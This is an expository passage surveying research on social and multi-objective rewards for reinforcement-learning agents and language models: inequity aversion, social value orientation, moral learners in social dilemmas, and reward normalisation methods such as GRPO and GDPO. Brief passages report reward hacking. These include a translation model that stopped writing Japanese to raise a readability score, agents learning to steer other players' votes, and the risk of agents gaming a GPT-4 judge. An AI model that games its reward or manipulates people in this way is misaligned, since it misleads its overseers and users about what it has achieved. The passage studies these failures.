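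Hughes and colleagues tested the reward in two grid worlds with five agents, where each apple an agent collects is worth 1. In Cleanup, apples grow only if an agent leaves the orchard to clear waste from the water supply. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and an area stripped bare never recovers. An agent can also fine another, which reduces its own reward by 1 and the target's by 50. Because agents collect apples at different times, the reward depends on differences between their running totals, which fade with time and are visible to every agent.

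Selfish learners didn't reach good group outcomes in either game. In Cleanup, five agents with the guilt penalty learned an arrangement where two of them cleaned regularly, while the envy penalty didn't help. In Harvest, guilt helped only a little, but one envious agent among five was enough to make the harvest sustainable, because it fined those who took too much.

Envy as a social reward can also lead agents to harm each other. With α at 5, the value that gave the strongest results, an agent loses 12.5 in reward at every step when one of the four other agents is 10 points ahead. Fining the other agent closes that gap at once by making that agent worse off. Hughes and colleagues report that the envious groups in Harvest lost huge amounts to fines.

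Part of the benefit came from timing. Overharvesting brings an immediate reward, but the damage appears much later, so a selfish learner has trouble connecting the two. A penalty for being ahead of others arrives while the agent is still harvesting. In the experiments, delaying the penalties eliminated the benefit.

### A target for the split

McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, borrowed *social value orientation* from psychology. It describes how someone prefers to divide rewards between themselves and others, as an angle:

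θ = arctan(others' average reward ÷ own reward)

An agent that keeps everything has an angle of 0°, equal rewards give 45°, and an agent that leaves everything to the others has an angle of 90°. Each agent has a target angle θ*, and its reward is

U = r − w × |θ* − θ|

where w is the weight on the social term. This term depends only on the ratio of rewards. An agent with a target of 45° gets no extra social reward when everyone's payoff rises from 1 to 3, so mutual defection satisfies it as fully as mutual cooperation.

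McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, drawing five at a time to play Cleanup or a version of Harvest with separate patches of apples. In some populations all the agents had the same target, and in others the targets varied around an average. The table gives the group's total return and its equality, where 1 means that everyone received the same:

| Population | Harvest: return | Harvest: equality | Cleanup: return | Cleanup: equality |
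|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0° (selfish) | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All at 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All at 90° (altruistic) | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

In Harvest, agents that aimed for equal rewards got them but collected only about 13% more than selfish agents. Altruistic agents collected far more, but most of it went to a few of them. Altruists were rewarded for the apples others ate, but some agents still had to eat them. McKee and colleagues found that a minority specialised in eating while the rest did the cooperative work.

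They conclude that diverse populations learn better policies, and the median agent earned more in mixed populations than in uniform ones (27.8 compared with 15.8 in Harvest, and 14.4 compared with 4.2 in Cleanup). But the comparison doesn't isolate diversity, because the best mixed populations had an average target orientation of 75° and there were no uniform populations at 75°. Returns were close at 45°, the only average that both kinds of population shared. Among the mixed populations, a wider spread of targets went with a higher median return in Harvest when the average was high, but there was no clear effect in Cleanup. A high average orientation that stops short of pure altruism could explain much of the mixed populations' advantage.

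The orientations did change individual behaviour in sensible ways. In the two mixed populations examined closely, agents with higher targets more often left the last apple in a patch, kept further from others while harvesting, and cleaned more of the river. They also went to clean while there were still apples to pick.

### Rewards from moral theories

A social reward can also depend on what the agent does, whatever the result. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compared a selfish learner with five others whose rewards simplify ideas from moral philosophy:

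| Learner | Reward in each round |
|---|---|
| Selfish | Own payoff |
| Utilitarian | Own payoff plus partner's payoff |
| Deontological | −5 for defecting against a partner who cooperated last time, otherwise 0 |
| Equality | 1 minus the gap between the payoffs divided by their sum |
| Kindness | 5 for cooperating, otherwise 0 |
| Mixed | Half the equality reward, plus 0.5 for cooperating |

Every pair of types played 10,000 rounds in each of 100 runs. Each learner kept a table of action values and could see only the previous round's moves. In the prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the selfish learner always ended up defecting. The utilitarian, deontological, kindness and mixed learners cooperated with one another every time, and the selfish learner exploited them in 100% of runs.

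The equality learner protected itself better. It responded to the selfish learner's defection by defecting in every run. But it also exploited the other moral learners in 15–20% of runs, and it ended in mutual defection in half its runs against a copy of itself. Mutual defection and mutual cooperation both earn it the full reward of 1. With much longer training, it slowly became cooperative.

It is less clear why the deontological learner kept cooperating with a constant defector that exploited it. Under the published formula, the learner is penalized only for defecting against a partner who has just cooperated, so against a constant defector it earns 0 whatever it does. Its unfailing cooperation may reflect how the program breaks ties between equally valued actions rather than the norm itself.

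The mixed learner is this experiment's closest test of one goal against two, and it behaved almost exactly like the kindness learner. Under the reward formula, cooperating against a defector earns 0.7 (0.2 for equality and 0.5 for kindness), while defecting earns 0.5, all of it for equality. The weight on equality would have to exceed 0.625 for defecting to earn more in that round. Tennant and colleagues found that only very high weights on equality made the learner more defensive.

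Outcomes were better for everyone in other games. In the volunteer's dilemma, where mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players, the selfish learner reached mutual cooperation with the consistently cooperative learners in over 40% of runs and exploited them in 56–57%. In the stag hunt, where cooperating is the best reply to a cooperator, it cooperated with them in over 55% of runs. The danger from selfish learners therefore depends on the game, and a result from the prisoner's dilemma alone would overstate it.

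### Adopting a goal that the agent has to infer

All these rewards work only if the agent can observe its partner's payoffs or moves and knows what they mean. Tejwani and colleagues built agents that must infer their partner's goal before they can help with it. Their work extends an earlier model, the *Social MDP*, which multiplied the partner's estimated reward by a coefficient much like λ in the prisoner's dilemma.

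An agent's level determines how deeply it reasons about its partner. A level 0 agent has no social goal. A level 1 agent has one but assumes that its partner has only physical goals. A level 2 agent recognizes that its partner may have social goals too. Each extra level requires solving another layer of planning problems.

Tejwani and colleagues placed two robots in a 10-by-10 grid with an axe, a log and a water bucket, which the robots could push to a tree or a construction site. Combining the possible goals gave 72 scenarios. If each robot was nearer to the object the other wanted, a robot set to exchange would bring its partner that object and take the one it wanted in return, without any training on social examples. If one robot was unwilling, both went back to their own goals.

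Twelve people watched videos of all the scenarios and identified the intended interaction 82% of the time. The model recognised interactions from the robots' movements with 73% accuracy, compared with 46% for an earlier method that also infers goals from behaviour. Competition was the hardest to identify, at 62% for people and 47% for the model. These tests show that the behaviour looks like helping, but they don't measure how much sooner a robot reached its goal with a helpful robot than with a selfish one, which would be the relevant comparison.

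### Whose action helped?

Rewarding an agent for others' results makes credit assignment harder. If five agents share a reward for the total harvest, most of the change in any one agent's reward comes from what the other four do. An agent that leaves an apple to regrow may see its reward fall because another agent stripped a patch elsewhere.

Ivanov, Egorov and Shpilman (2021), in *Balancing Rational and Other-Regarding Preferences in Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, respond by learning the selfish and social parts separately. The agent chooses actions by

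Q = (1 − λ) × Q(own) + λ × Q(social)

If the social part is everyone's total return, including the agent's own, the combined objective amounts to the agent's own return plus λ times the others' returns, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Keeping the social part separate lets the designer train it with methods built for teams. One of these, COMA, compares the agent's action with its alternatives while holding everyone else's actions fixed.

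Suppose the expected group total is 40 if the agent leaves an apple and 37 if it eats it (the numbers are invented), and the agent currently does each half the time. The baseline is the average of the two, 38.5, so leaving the apple has a social advantage of 1.5 and eating it has a social advantage of −1.5. A bad decision by another agent lowers both totals but doesn't necessarily change the difference between them. In the version based on action values, the selfish part also learns from the action that the combined values will select next, which avoids the illusion of control that affects modular agents.

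Ivanov and colleagues begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 10 points. One player can also sacrifice itself, taking 0 so that its partner gets 21. Their learners defected when λ was 0.3 or below and cooperated when it was from 0.4 to 0.8. When λ was 0.9 or above, the player with the option sacrificed itself, giving up 10 points to raise the total by 1.

Something similar happened in Eldorado, a survival game where two agents need food and water and can attack to steal each other's supplies. Because they kept fighting, selfish agents survived only about 800 of the 1,000 steps on average. In one version of the method, fully social agents lived longer on average, but one of them collected all the resources. Lowering λ to 0.5 gave the best result, with both agents surviving. *Balancing Individual Preferences and Shared Objectives in Multiagent Reinforcement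 Learning* (Durugkar, Liebman and Stone) also found that agents with some preferences of their own can do better on a shared task than agents that pursue only that task.

Agents that received the summed rewards did worse than selfish ones in Eldorado. Each death brought a reward of −1, but an agent whose own episode had ended received no penalty if the other died later. The agents therefore raced to die first. Ivanov and colleagues avoid this by adding up the agents' predicted returns instead of their rewards at each step, so a partner's expected death counts even if the agent's own episode ends first.

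The same change makes it practical to reward the agents according to how the worst-off agent does. Using the lowest reward at each step would require every step to be fair, whereas using the lowest predicted return requires fairness only over time. In Harvest, agents trained on the lowest reward at each step did very badly. Those trained on the lowest predicted return gathered slightly fewer apples than agents maximising the total, but shared them much more evenly.

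In Harvest, agents trained with plain reward mixing, without separate credit assignment, gathered more apples than Ivanov and colleagues' agents. The latter gathered over 800 per episode, compared with about 200 for selfish agents. The researchers suggest that the method's extra complexity can hurt performance. With only three runs per condition, the safest reading is that separate credit assignment matters a great deal in some games and little in others.

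### When some of the partners are selfish

A reward that produces good results among similar agents can leave an agent open to exploitation by different ones. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their guilty agents, which sustain cooperation in Cleanup only if they make up most of the group. A selfish newcomer can stay in the orchard while the guilty agents clean.

If agents can choose their partners, cooperators might be able to avoid defectors. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) tested this in *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, using populations of 16. There were nine types of agent: the selfish learner, four of the moral learners from their earlier work and four antisocial opposites, such as one rewarded for aggression. Each population had eight agents of one type and one of each other type. In each of 30,000 episodes, every agent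 chose a partner based on everyone's last move and played one round of the prisoner's dilemma.

Cooperation reached about 70% when most agents were utilitarian or kind, but only 60% when most were deontological. The deontological agents had learned to choose defectors as partners. They were penalized only for defecting against a cooperator, and the surest way to avoid the penalty was never to play with one. The aggressive agents exploited them repeatedly, and the deontological agents earned the lowest game payoffs of any type. They followed the rule their designers had written, but it covered only how to treat cooperators and gave them no reason to seek cooperators out.

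Selfish agents defected most of the time in most populations, and prosocial agents generally earned less than selfish or antisocial ones. Selfish agents cooperated more in populations where most agents valued equality, about 40% of the time, compared with 10% late in training among utilitarians. Equality learners sometimes defect, so a selfish agent can't count on exploiting them. This fits the two-player results, in which the equality learner was the only moral type that didn't simply let itself be exploited.

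### Changing the degree of cooperation

An agent with a fixed λ can't become more guarded when it meets a defector. *Exploring the Impact of Tunable Agents in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (O'Callaghan and Mannion, 2021) describes agents whose cooperativeness a designer can adjust after training. The agent's network receives the goal weights as input along with the image of the game. The weights change from one training episode to the next, so the network learns to act under many different weightings.

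Their version of the Wolfpack game has two predators chasing a randomly moving prey on a 16-by-16 grid. A predator receives separate rewards for a *lone capture*, when no other predator is within three squares, and a *team capture*, when another is close by. Penalties for wasted time and collisions have small fixed weights, and the remaining 0.97 of the weight is split between the two kinds of capture. During 80,000 training episodes, each predator independently drew one of five possible splits.

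After training, raising the weight on team captures steadily increased how often the predators hunted together, including at weights they had never trained on. With a high weight, they typically met first and then approached the prey from different sides, whereas with a low weight they raced each other to it. The behaviour also carried over to games with a third predator. Agents trained separately for a single weighting caught the prey slightly more often than those trained on several.

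At first, pairs of fixed cooperative agents did surprisingly badly, which nearly misled the researchers. The partners were two copies of one network, so they often moved onto the same square. Each then saw no partner to cooperate with, and both took identical actions until the episode ended. Training the partners separately solved the problem.

Wolfpack gives only limited evidence about social dilemmas, though. In O'Callaghan and Mannion's measurements, a predator earned more reward by cooperating, whatever the other predator did, so it had no incentive to defect. The agent also gets the team reward for hunting with others, regardless of how its partner fares. A person sets the weights before each episode, so the agent doesn't yet decide when to stop cooperating.

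In *Social Behavior as a Key to Learning-based Multi-Agent Pathfinding Dilemmas*, He, Duhan and colleagues (2024) let the agent make that decision. Their robots must reach separate destinations without colliding, and identical selfish robots can block each other indefinitely in a narrow corridor. Each robot predicts which other robot is most likely to affect its route, then chooses a social value orientation towards it. One can give way while the other goes ahead, and they can swap roles at the next bottleneck. The system outperformed other learned planners on random, room-like and maze-like maps. However, these robots gain nothing by pretending to be selfish, and they tell their neighbours which orientation they have chosen. *Social adaptation* is harder among strangers. The test suite *OpenSocialJax* (2026) measures it in social dilemmas where the environment also keeps changing.

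### Language models in mixed-motive games

The agents in most of these experiments learned from scratch, but language models start with habits from human text and later training, often including a tendency to cooperate. Recent work has found that these habits often do not survive when the model pursues a payoff. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that reasoning models become free-riders in public goods games, in which players benefit from a common fund whether or not they contribute.

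In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train several open models, with each agent maximising its own return. The agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the usual names removed, and two games about dividing items. In all three, the models' rewards fell to the level of greedy play. The greedy agents also exploited the cooperation of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model that the researchers had not trained in this way.

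A simplified version of one of the dividing games shows how little an agent may gain from greed. Two players divide ten hats and ten balls. One values hats at 10 each and balls at 1, and the other has the opposite values. If each claims only the items it values most, both get 100. If both claim everything, the game splits the items equally and both get 55. If one claims everything while the other holds back, the first gets 105 and the second gets 50. The greedy player gains 5 points and its partner loses 50, so an agent with λ above 0.1 would hold back, while an agent with λ at 0 would claim everything.

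Besides adding a social reward, designers can teach an agent a preference by example. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o into two agents, one using a small set of answers generated from a self-interested formula and the other using answers from a formula with a moral term. The agents behaved differently across several economic games, although their choices sometimes contradicted their stated beliefs about what others would do. Language models can be exploited too. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) notes earlier findings that moral constraints can encourage a model to cooperate but make it easier for self-interested agents to exploit.

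A reward for social effects does not have to promote other people's welfare either, and an agent can become much better at influencing people without gaining any concern for them. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, agents learned to steer other players' votes when the reward explicitly measured that effect.

Piche and colleagues tried to produce cooperation without giving the agent a second goal. Their method, *Advantage Alignment*, which they adapted from earlier work on small networks, keeps the agent's own return as the objective but changes how it learns. In place of its own advantage A₁ at each step, the agent uses

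A₁ + βγ × A₂ × (discounted sum of its own past advantages)

where A₂ is the partner's advantage and β sets the strength of the extra term. Suppose a concession has an advantage of −1 for the agent and 1.5 for its partner, with β at 1 and γ at 0.9. If the agent's recent advantages sum to 2, the concession scores −1 + 2.7, or 1.7, and becomes more likely. If they sum to −2, it scores −3.7 and becomes less likely. The agent therefore learns to help a partner when things have been going well for it and to withhold help when they haven't.

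Agents trained this way earned more together than ordinary learners in all three games, and greedy opponents could not exploit them. When Piche and colleagues froze one and trained a selfish agent against it, the selfish agent moved towards cooperation because greedy play no longer earned it more reward. Training requires access to the partner's rewards, but the trained agent needs only what it can observe in the game. All three games had just two players, so an agent could easily direct its response at whoever caused the harm. In a game with more players, such as Cleanup, an agent that stopped cleaning to punish one free-rider would leave fewer apples for everyone.

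## Why training can improve one goal and neglect another

An agent can learn to pursue only one of its goals even when its reward combines the right goals with sensible weights. The weights describe what the finished agent should prefer, but what it learns also depends on the scores it gets during training and on how the algorithm processes them.

### Goals scored on different scales

Suppose the shift agent gets 0 to 10 points for progress on the shift and 0 to 1 for the relationship, and the designer adds the two. If the scores are independent and their distributions have the same shape, the shift score's standard deviation (roughly, its typical distance from the average) is ten times as large, so its variance, the square of that, is 100 times as large. The variances of independent scores add up, so the shift score accounts for 100/101, or about 99%, of the variance in the total. When one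 message scores higher than another, it is nearly always because it made more progress on the shift.

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this in *MO-GRPO* for GRPO, which scores each attempt against others at the same prompt. When rewards are uncorrelated, each reward's correlation with the advantage equals its standard deviation divided by that of the total reward. Here the correlation is 0.995 for the shift and 0.10 for the relationship. Adding 50 points to every relationship score would change nothing, because only the spread of the scores matters.

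Dividing the shift score by 10 would fix the imbalance at the start of training, but the scores' spreads change as the agent learns. Once the colleague almost always agrees, the shift score hardly varies, and most of the remaining variation comes from the relationship score.

Ichihara and colleagues normalise each reward separately before adding them, which gives uncorrelated rewards equal influence. They first tested this on a choice among 50 actions with three rewards, whose noise had standard deviations of about 10, 1 and 0.1. GRPO learned the two less noisy rewards slowly or not at all. All three rewards had the same best action on average, so the test shows that a noisy reward can slow or prevent learning of the others, but it doesn't show an agent sacrificing one goal for another.

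In their translation experiment, training did sacrifice one goal for another. They trained language models to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another, with a wider spread, for readability. GRPO raised a Llama model's readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered its accuracy score from 0.65 to 0.60. The model had learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. This is *reward hacking*, raising the measured reward without achieving what it was meant to measure. A separate language model rated the GRPO-trained model's translations better than the original model's only 35.6% of the time, compared with 68.8% for separate normalisation. With two other starting models, though, GRPO's translations still beat the original models' translations, so the imbalance doesn't always make the translations worse overall.

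Rescaling is harder when nobody knows how the scales compare. Shelton (2000), in *Balancing Multiple Sources of Reward in Reinforcement Learning*, imagines a home entertainment system that chooses television programmes and has a feedback dial for each resident. A resident who gives scores twice as large as another's shouldn't get twice the control.

Shelton's algorithm therefore never compares scores from different people. It gives each person an equal number of votes to spread over situations and actions, and the agent's policy is the average of the votes. The algorithm searches for a Nash equilibrium among these votes.

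In one test, an agent stood at a junction between two loops, each rewarded by a different source. An agent maximising the summed reward could circle one loop forever, since switching would add nothing to the total. Under the voting scheme, both sources cast most of their votes at the junction, and the agent chose a loop at random each time it returned. If one source left, the agent switched to the other's preferred policy without further training.

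Equal votes make more sense for the residents of a house than for the goals of a single agent, because a designer may want confidentiality to count for more than a friendly tone. Shelton also argues that no source could gain by lying about its rewards, but the equilibrium only guarantees that no source could gain by changing its own votes while the others stay fixed. A false report could lead the algorithm to change the other votes too.

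### What normalisation erases

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, show what this does to summed rewards. Suppose the agent makes two attempts at a request and gets 1 point for each goal it meets:

| Totals for the two attempts | Advantages under GRPO | Advantages with separate normalisation |
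|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −1.41 and 1.41 |
| 1 and 1, each meeting a different goal | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

When one attempt in a group of two meets neither goal, GRPO gives the other attempt the same advantage whether it meets one goal or both. The problem arises when comparing attempts from different groups. Within a single group, three attempts that total 0, 1 and 2 still get different advantages of −1, 0 and 1.

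GDPO, short for group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization, normalises each reward within the group, as Ichihara and colleagues do, and adds the results. It then normalises the sums across the whole training batch, so that updates don't grow with the number of rewards. Liu and colleagues compared it with GRPO on calling software tools in the correct format and on solving mathematics problems in at most 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words). AIME is a difficult mathematics competition:

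| Model and measure | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, tools: accuracy | 17.9% | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, tools: correct format | 4.7% | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B, AIME: accuracy | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B, AIME: too long | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B, AIME: accuracy | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B, AIME: too long | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
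| Qwen3 4B, AIME: accuracy | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% |
| Qwen3 4B, AIME: too long | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

GDPO did better than GRPO on every measure in the table, but all three mathematics models were still less accurate on AIME after training than before. GDPO's lead was smaller on easier tests, and GRPO was slightly ahead on a few of them.

The tool-calling result also mixes two effects. The accuracy reward ran from −3 to 3 and the format reward from 0 to 1, so normalising them separately corrected a difference in scale as well as restoring the lost distinction. Liu and colleagues also tried restoring the distinction by not dividing by the standard deviation, but the model then never learned the format and scored 0% for correct format.

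An independent comparison found a smaller benefit from GDPO. In *ORPG*, Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to be both helpful and harmless. The model scored 5.17 for helpfulness and 6.44 for harmlessness when trained with GDPO, compared with 5.11 and 6.41 with GRPO. The difference in harmlessness was smaller than the variation between runs.

Normalising each goal's scores separately doesn't help when the attempts that do better on one goal do worse on the other. Suppose two messages get the shift covered but offend the colleague, and a third does the reverse. The normalised shift scores are 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15, and the relationship scores are −0.58, −0.58 and 1.15. Liu and colleagues give this as a case where GDPO keeps non-zero advantages, but with equal weights the two goals' advantages cancel when the algorithm adds them. That may be the right outcome, since all three messages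 have the same total score.

*GD²PO* (2026) treats such cancellation as a flaw and discards attempts whose rewards strongly conflict. *GPDPO* (2026) recovers some of the discarded information by comparing attempts in pairs. The agent can still learn from a message with mixed results if it scores higher than another message on both goals. Late in one training run, GPDPO's average correctness reward was 1.63, compared with 1.42 for GRPO and 1.40 for GD²PO.

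Giving every reward equal influence can exaggerate small differences, which is a particular problem for social goals. If eight polite messages get relationship ratings between 0.81 and 0.83, normalising each reward separately stretches these differences until they count as much as the difference between a covered shift and an uncovered one. When a language model supplies the ratings, much of the variation between them may be noise.

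### Updates that pull in different directions

Even when the goals' scores are comparable, training on one goal can undo progress on another. For each goal, a learner can compute a *gradient*, the direction of change in the model's parameters that would raise that goal's return fastest. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020) defines two gradients as conflicting when the cosine of the angle between them is negative, so the angle exceeds 90°. A small step along either gradient then lowers the other goal's return.

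Suppose a model has two parameters, and the gradient is (4, 0) for the shift and (−1, 1) for the relationship. These gradients are 135° apart, and adding them gives the step (3, 1). Multiplying a small step by a goal's gradient, entry by entry, and adding the results gives the step's effect on that goal. This step improves the shift by 12 units and worsens the relationship by 2.

The 2020 paper's method, PCGrad, removes the part of each gradient that opposes the other. The shift's gradient becomes (2, 2) and the relationship's becomes (0, 1). Their sum is (2, 3), which improves the shift by 8 and the relationship by 1.

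But (2, 3) is also 1.25 times the shift's original gradient plus 3 times the relationship's. With two goals, PCGrad therefore produces a weighted sum of the original gradients, with weights that change at every step. In this example, a fixed weight on the relationship 2.4 times as large as the shift's would have moved the model in the same direction.

PCGrad also doesn't account for which compromise between goals is best. When two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, it removes both and training stops, even if the current balance heavily favours one goal. Training on a weighted sum of the goals would continue towards the balance set by its weights.

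Later tests give little reason to expect projection to beat a well-tuned sum. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (2022) found that a sum with suitable weights matched specialised methods on language and vision tasks, but did not settle the question for reinforcement learning. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) included reinforcement learning and found that no specialised method consistently beat a plain sum with standard stabilising techniques. The sum also needs less computation and memory, because most of the specialised methods compute and store a separate gradient for each task.

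Joshi, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks*, trained one network on 50 robot-arm tasks. Plain PPO succeeded 63.3% of the time and PCGrad 59.7%, with overlapping margins of error. GRPO and a method that adjusted the tasks' weights during training both reached 74.5%. On an obstacle course for four-legged robots, PPO and PCGrad were nearly equal.

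Joshi and colleagues found the conflicts mainly in the critic, the network that estimates returns, rather than in the policy. GRPO has no critic, so language models trained with it avoid that source of conflict. These robots also did one task at a time, whereas all of a social agent's goals apply to the same message.

A humanoid robot gives a closer comparison, because it had to walk at a target heading and speed while following five style preferences, such as arm swing and energy use. In *One Policy, Many Styles*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined the goals at different stages of learning. Adding the rewards at the start gave a task score of 0.76, compared with 0.39 for PCGrad and 0.41 for adding the goals' separate losses just before the update. It also produced about three times the *hypervolume*, a measure of how good and how varied the available trade-offs are.

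The methods that combined the goals later were more precise. Under PCGrad, changing one style preference affected its own goal about 2.1 times as much as the others, compared with 1.6 times when the researchers added the rewards. In a second simulation, which did not use PCGrad, combining the goals later gave the larger hypervolume, and the task scores were almost equal. The best stage for combining the goals therefore depends on the setting. PCGrad performed about as well as adding the losses.

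Fang and colleagues found that projection may achieve so little partly because the gradients sometimes don't conflict. In their helpfulness and harmlessness experiment, they recorded no conflicts with either a plain sum of the gradients or PCGrad. PCGrad therefore had nothing to remove, and the small differences between its scores (5.21 and 6.71) and those of the plain sum (5.19 and 6.70) must come from chance.

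A difference in the gradients' sizes mattered much more. If one gradient is 16 times as long as another, their sum points almost entirely in the longer one's direction, even when they don't conflict. Fang and colleagues' method shifts the update part of the way towards the one that a ratio of 4 to 1 would give. This raised the scores to 5.56 and 6.86, and also handling conflicts raised them only slightly more, to 5.59 and 6.90. *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about models that handle both text and images. When their gradients are nearly at right angles, PCGrad barely changes them, so the difference in size remains.

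In social dilemmas, conflicts are more likely to matter. Kim and Sycara (2025), in *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment*, trained agents on both their own return and the group's average. When the two gradients conflict, their method, FCGrad, follows the gradient of whichever return is lower, after removing the part that would harm the other. Otherwise it uses a weighted sum. The table shows how unequal the agents' returns were, using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone gets the same:

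| Method | Coins | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of gradients | 0.048 | 0.266 | 0.146 |
| PCGrad | 0.039 | 0.469 | 0.101 |
| FCGrad | 0.010 | 0.223 | 0.093 |

In Cleanup, FCGrad's average return was also close to that of agents trained only on the group's return. Some of those agents cleaned while another took most of the apples. PCGrad may have done poorly there because it averages the two adjusted gradients equally, while FCGrad and the weighted sum both put 0.7 of the weight on the group's return. Kim and Sycara did not tune the weighted sum separately, so these results don't show that FCGrad beats the best weighted sum.

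### The easier goal comes first

A model learns to give short answers much more easily than correct ones. In Liu and colleagues' mathematics experiment, both GRPO and GDPO reached an almost perfect length score within about 100 of the 500 training steps, while correctness fell. Correctness later recovered more under GDPO than under GRPO, where it began to fall again after about 400 steps.

Giving length less weight, the obvious remedy, had surprisingly little effect. When Liu and colleagues cut the weight from 1 to 0.75 and then to 0.5, the share of overlong AIME answers changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. The share clearly rose only when they cut the weight to 0.25.

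GRPO's normalisation probably explains part of this. When every attempt at a problem is wrong, only length distinguishes them. Dividing by the group's standard deviation then cancels the weight on length, so weights of 1 and 0.25 have the same effect. In the shift example, an agent whose colleague refuses every request would learn only about tone, however little weight tone had. Normalisation can't be the whole explanation, because GDPO applies its weights after normalising each reward and was almost as insensitive to them.

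Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, also found that changing the fixed weights had little effect. They used GRPO to train a model to solve mathematics problems accurately, concisely and clearly. Halving the weight on accuracy from 0.5 to 0.25 left accuracy almost unchanged, at 83.7% compared with 83.2%, and shortened the average answer from 701 to 650 tokens.

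They argue that a goal the model has already mastered shouldn't keep receiving the same share of training. One of their methods uses the goals' gradients to shift weight towards the goals with more room to improve. *Beyond Reasoning Gains* (2025) describes a similar approach. The rewards for correct format ended up with the lowest weights, and the model became more accurate while still following the format.

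Lu and colleagues' other method multiplies the whole reward by a larger factor when the model finds a new trade-off. With GRPO and the higher weight on accuracy, it scored 85.0%, compared with 83.2% for fixed weights. But standard GRPO would cancel any factor that applies equally to a whole group, so the gain may come from chance variation between runs.

Liu and colleagues had more success when they rewarded the easy goal, a short answer, only if the answer was also correct. With GDPO, this change raised the 7B model's accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the 55.4% it had before training. The share of overlong answers also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%, but stayed far below the 85.6% before training. Adjusting the weight on length now had a steady, predictable effect.

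Fang and colleagues also let length affect training only among correct answers. Training raised their model's average accuracy on five mathematics tests by about 1.1 points, to 66.7%, and made its answers 19% shorter. Models trained with GRPO, GDPO and GD²PO gave even shorter answers but were 59% to 61% accurate. Part of their method's advantage may therefore come from the length rule rather than from how it treats gradients.

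A stricter approach ranks the goals by importance. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (Jang, Campos and Qi, 2026) trains a specialist model for each goal. For each of its answers, a student model then learns from the specialist for the most important goal on which the answer falls short. The method removes any part of the specialist's guidance that conflicts with a more important goal. With two specialists, the student kept all the gains in accuracy and quality of reasoning, but only 46.9% of the gain in conciseness.

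These fixes suit goals like brevity, which has little value in a wrong answer. They suit courtesy less well, because courtesy still matters when the colleague says no. If the agent earned its relationship reward only when it got the shift covered, it would have no reason to respond politely to a refusal. A designer could instead reward a covered shift only if the relationship stayed above some minimum, but the harder goal would then depend on the easier one, the reverse of the arrangement that worked for mathematics.

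## Training language agents on both task success and relationships

Courtesy is harder to score than brevity, because a simple program can't detect whether a message has offended someone. Researchers who train language agents on social goals therefore have them role-play conversations and use another language model to score the results. Much of this work builds on an environment that Zhou, Zhu and colleagues introduced in *SOTOPIA* (2023).

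### Role-play with private goals

Each SOTOPIA conversation has two characters, played by language models or by people. Both know the setting, but each has a private goal. In one scenario, a seller is asking $100 for an antique chair. The buyer's goal is to get it for $80, and the seller's is to get $90. The characters alternate for at most 20 turns, and on each turn they can speak, gesture, act, stay silent or leave. Friends and relatives can see each other's profiles except for any secrets, while strangers see none of the other's profile. The original version has 40 characters and 90 scenarios.

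At the end, a judge scores each character on seven dimensions. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge and compared its ratings of model-played characters with ratings by people:

| Dimension | Scale | Correlation between GPT-4 and people |
|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0 to 10 | 0.71 |
| Financial and material benefits | −5 to 5 | 0.62 |
| Relationship | −5 to 5 | 0.56 |
| Believability | 0 to 10 | 0.45 |
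| Knowledge gained | 0 to 10 | 0.33 |
| Social rules | −10 to 0 | 0.33 |
| Secrets | −10 to 0 | 0.22 |

Characters can only lose points for secrets and social rules, because Zhou and colleagues treat keeping secrets and following rules as the minimum expected. The overall score is a plain average of the seven dimensions, and each scale spans ten points, so every dimension has the same weight.

GPT-4's ratings tracked people's fairly well on goals but only moderately on relationships. When they differed, GPT-4's were more often too high than too low. *SOTOPIA-π* (2024) nevertheless used GPT-4's ratings as a training signal. This is cheap, but an agent can then raise its score by learning what GPT-4 rates highly, whether or not people would agree.

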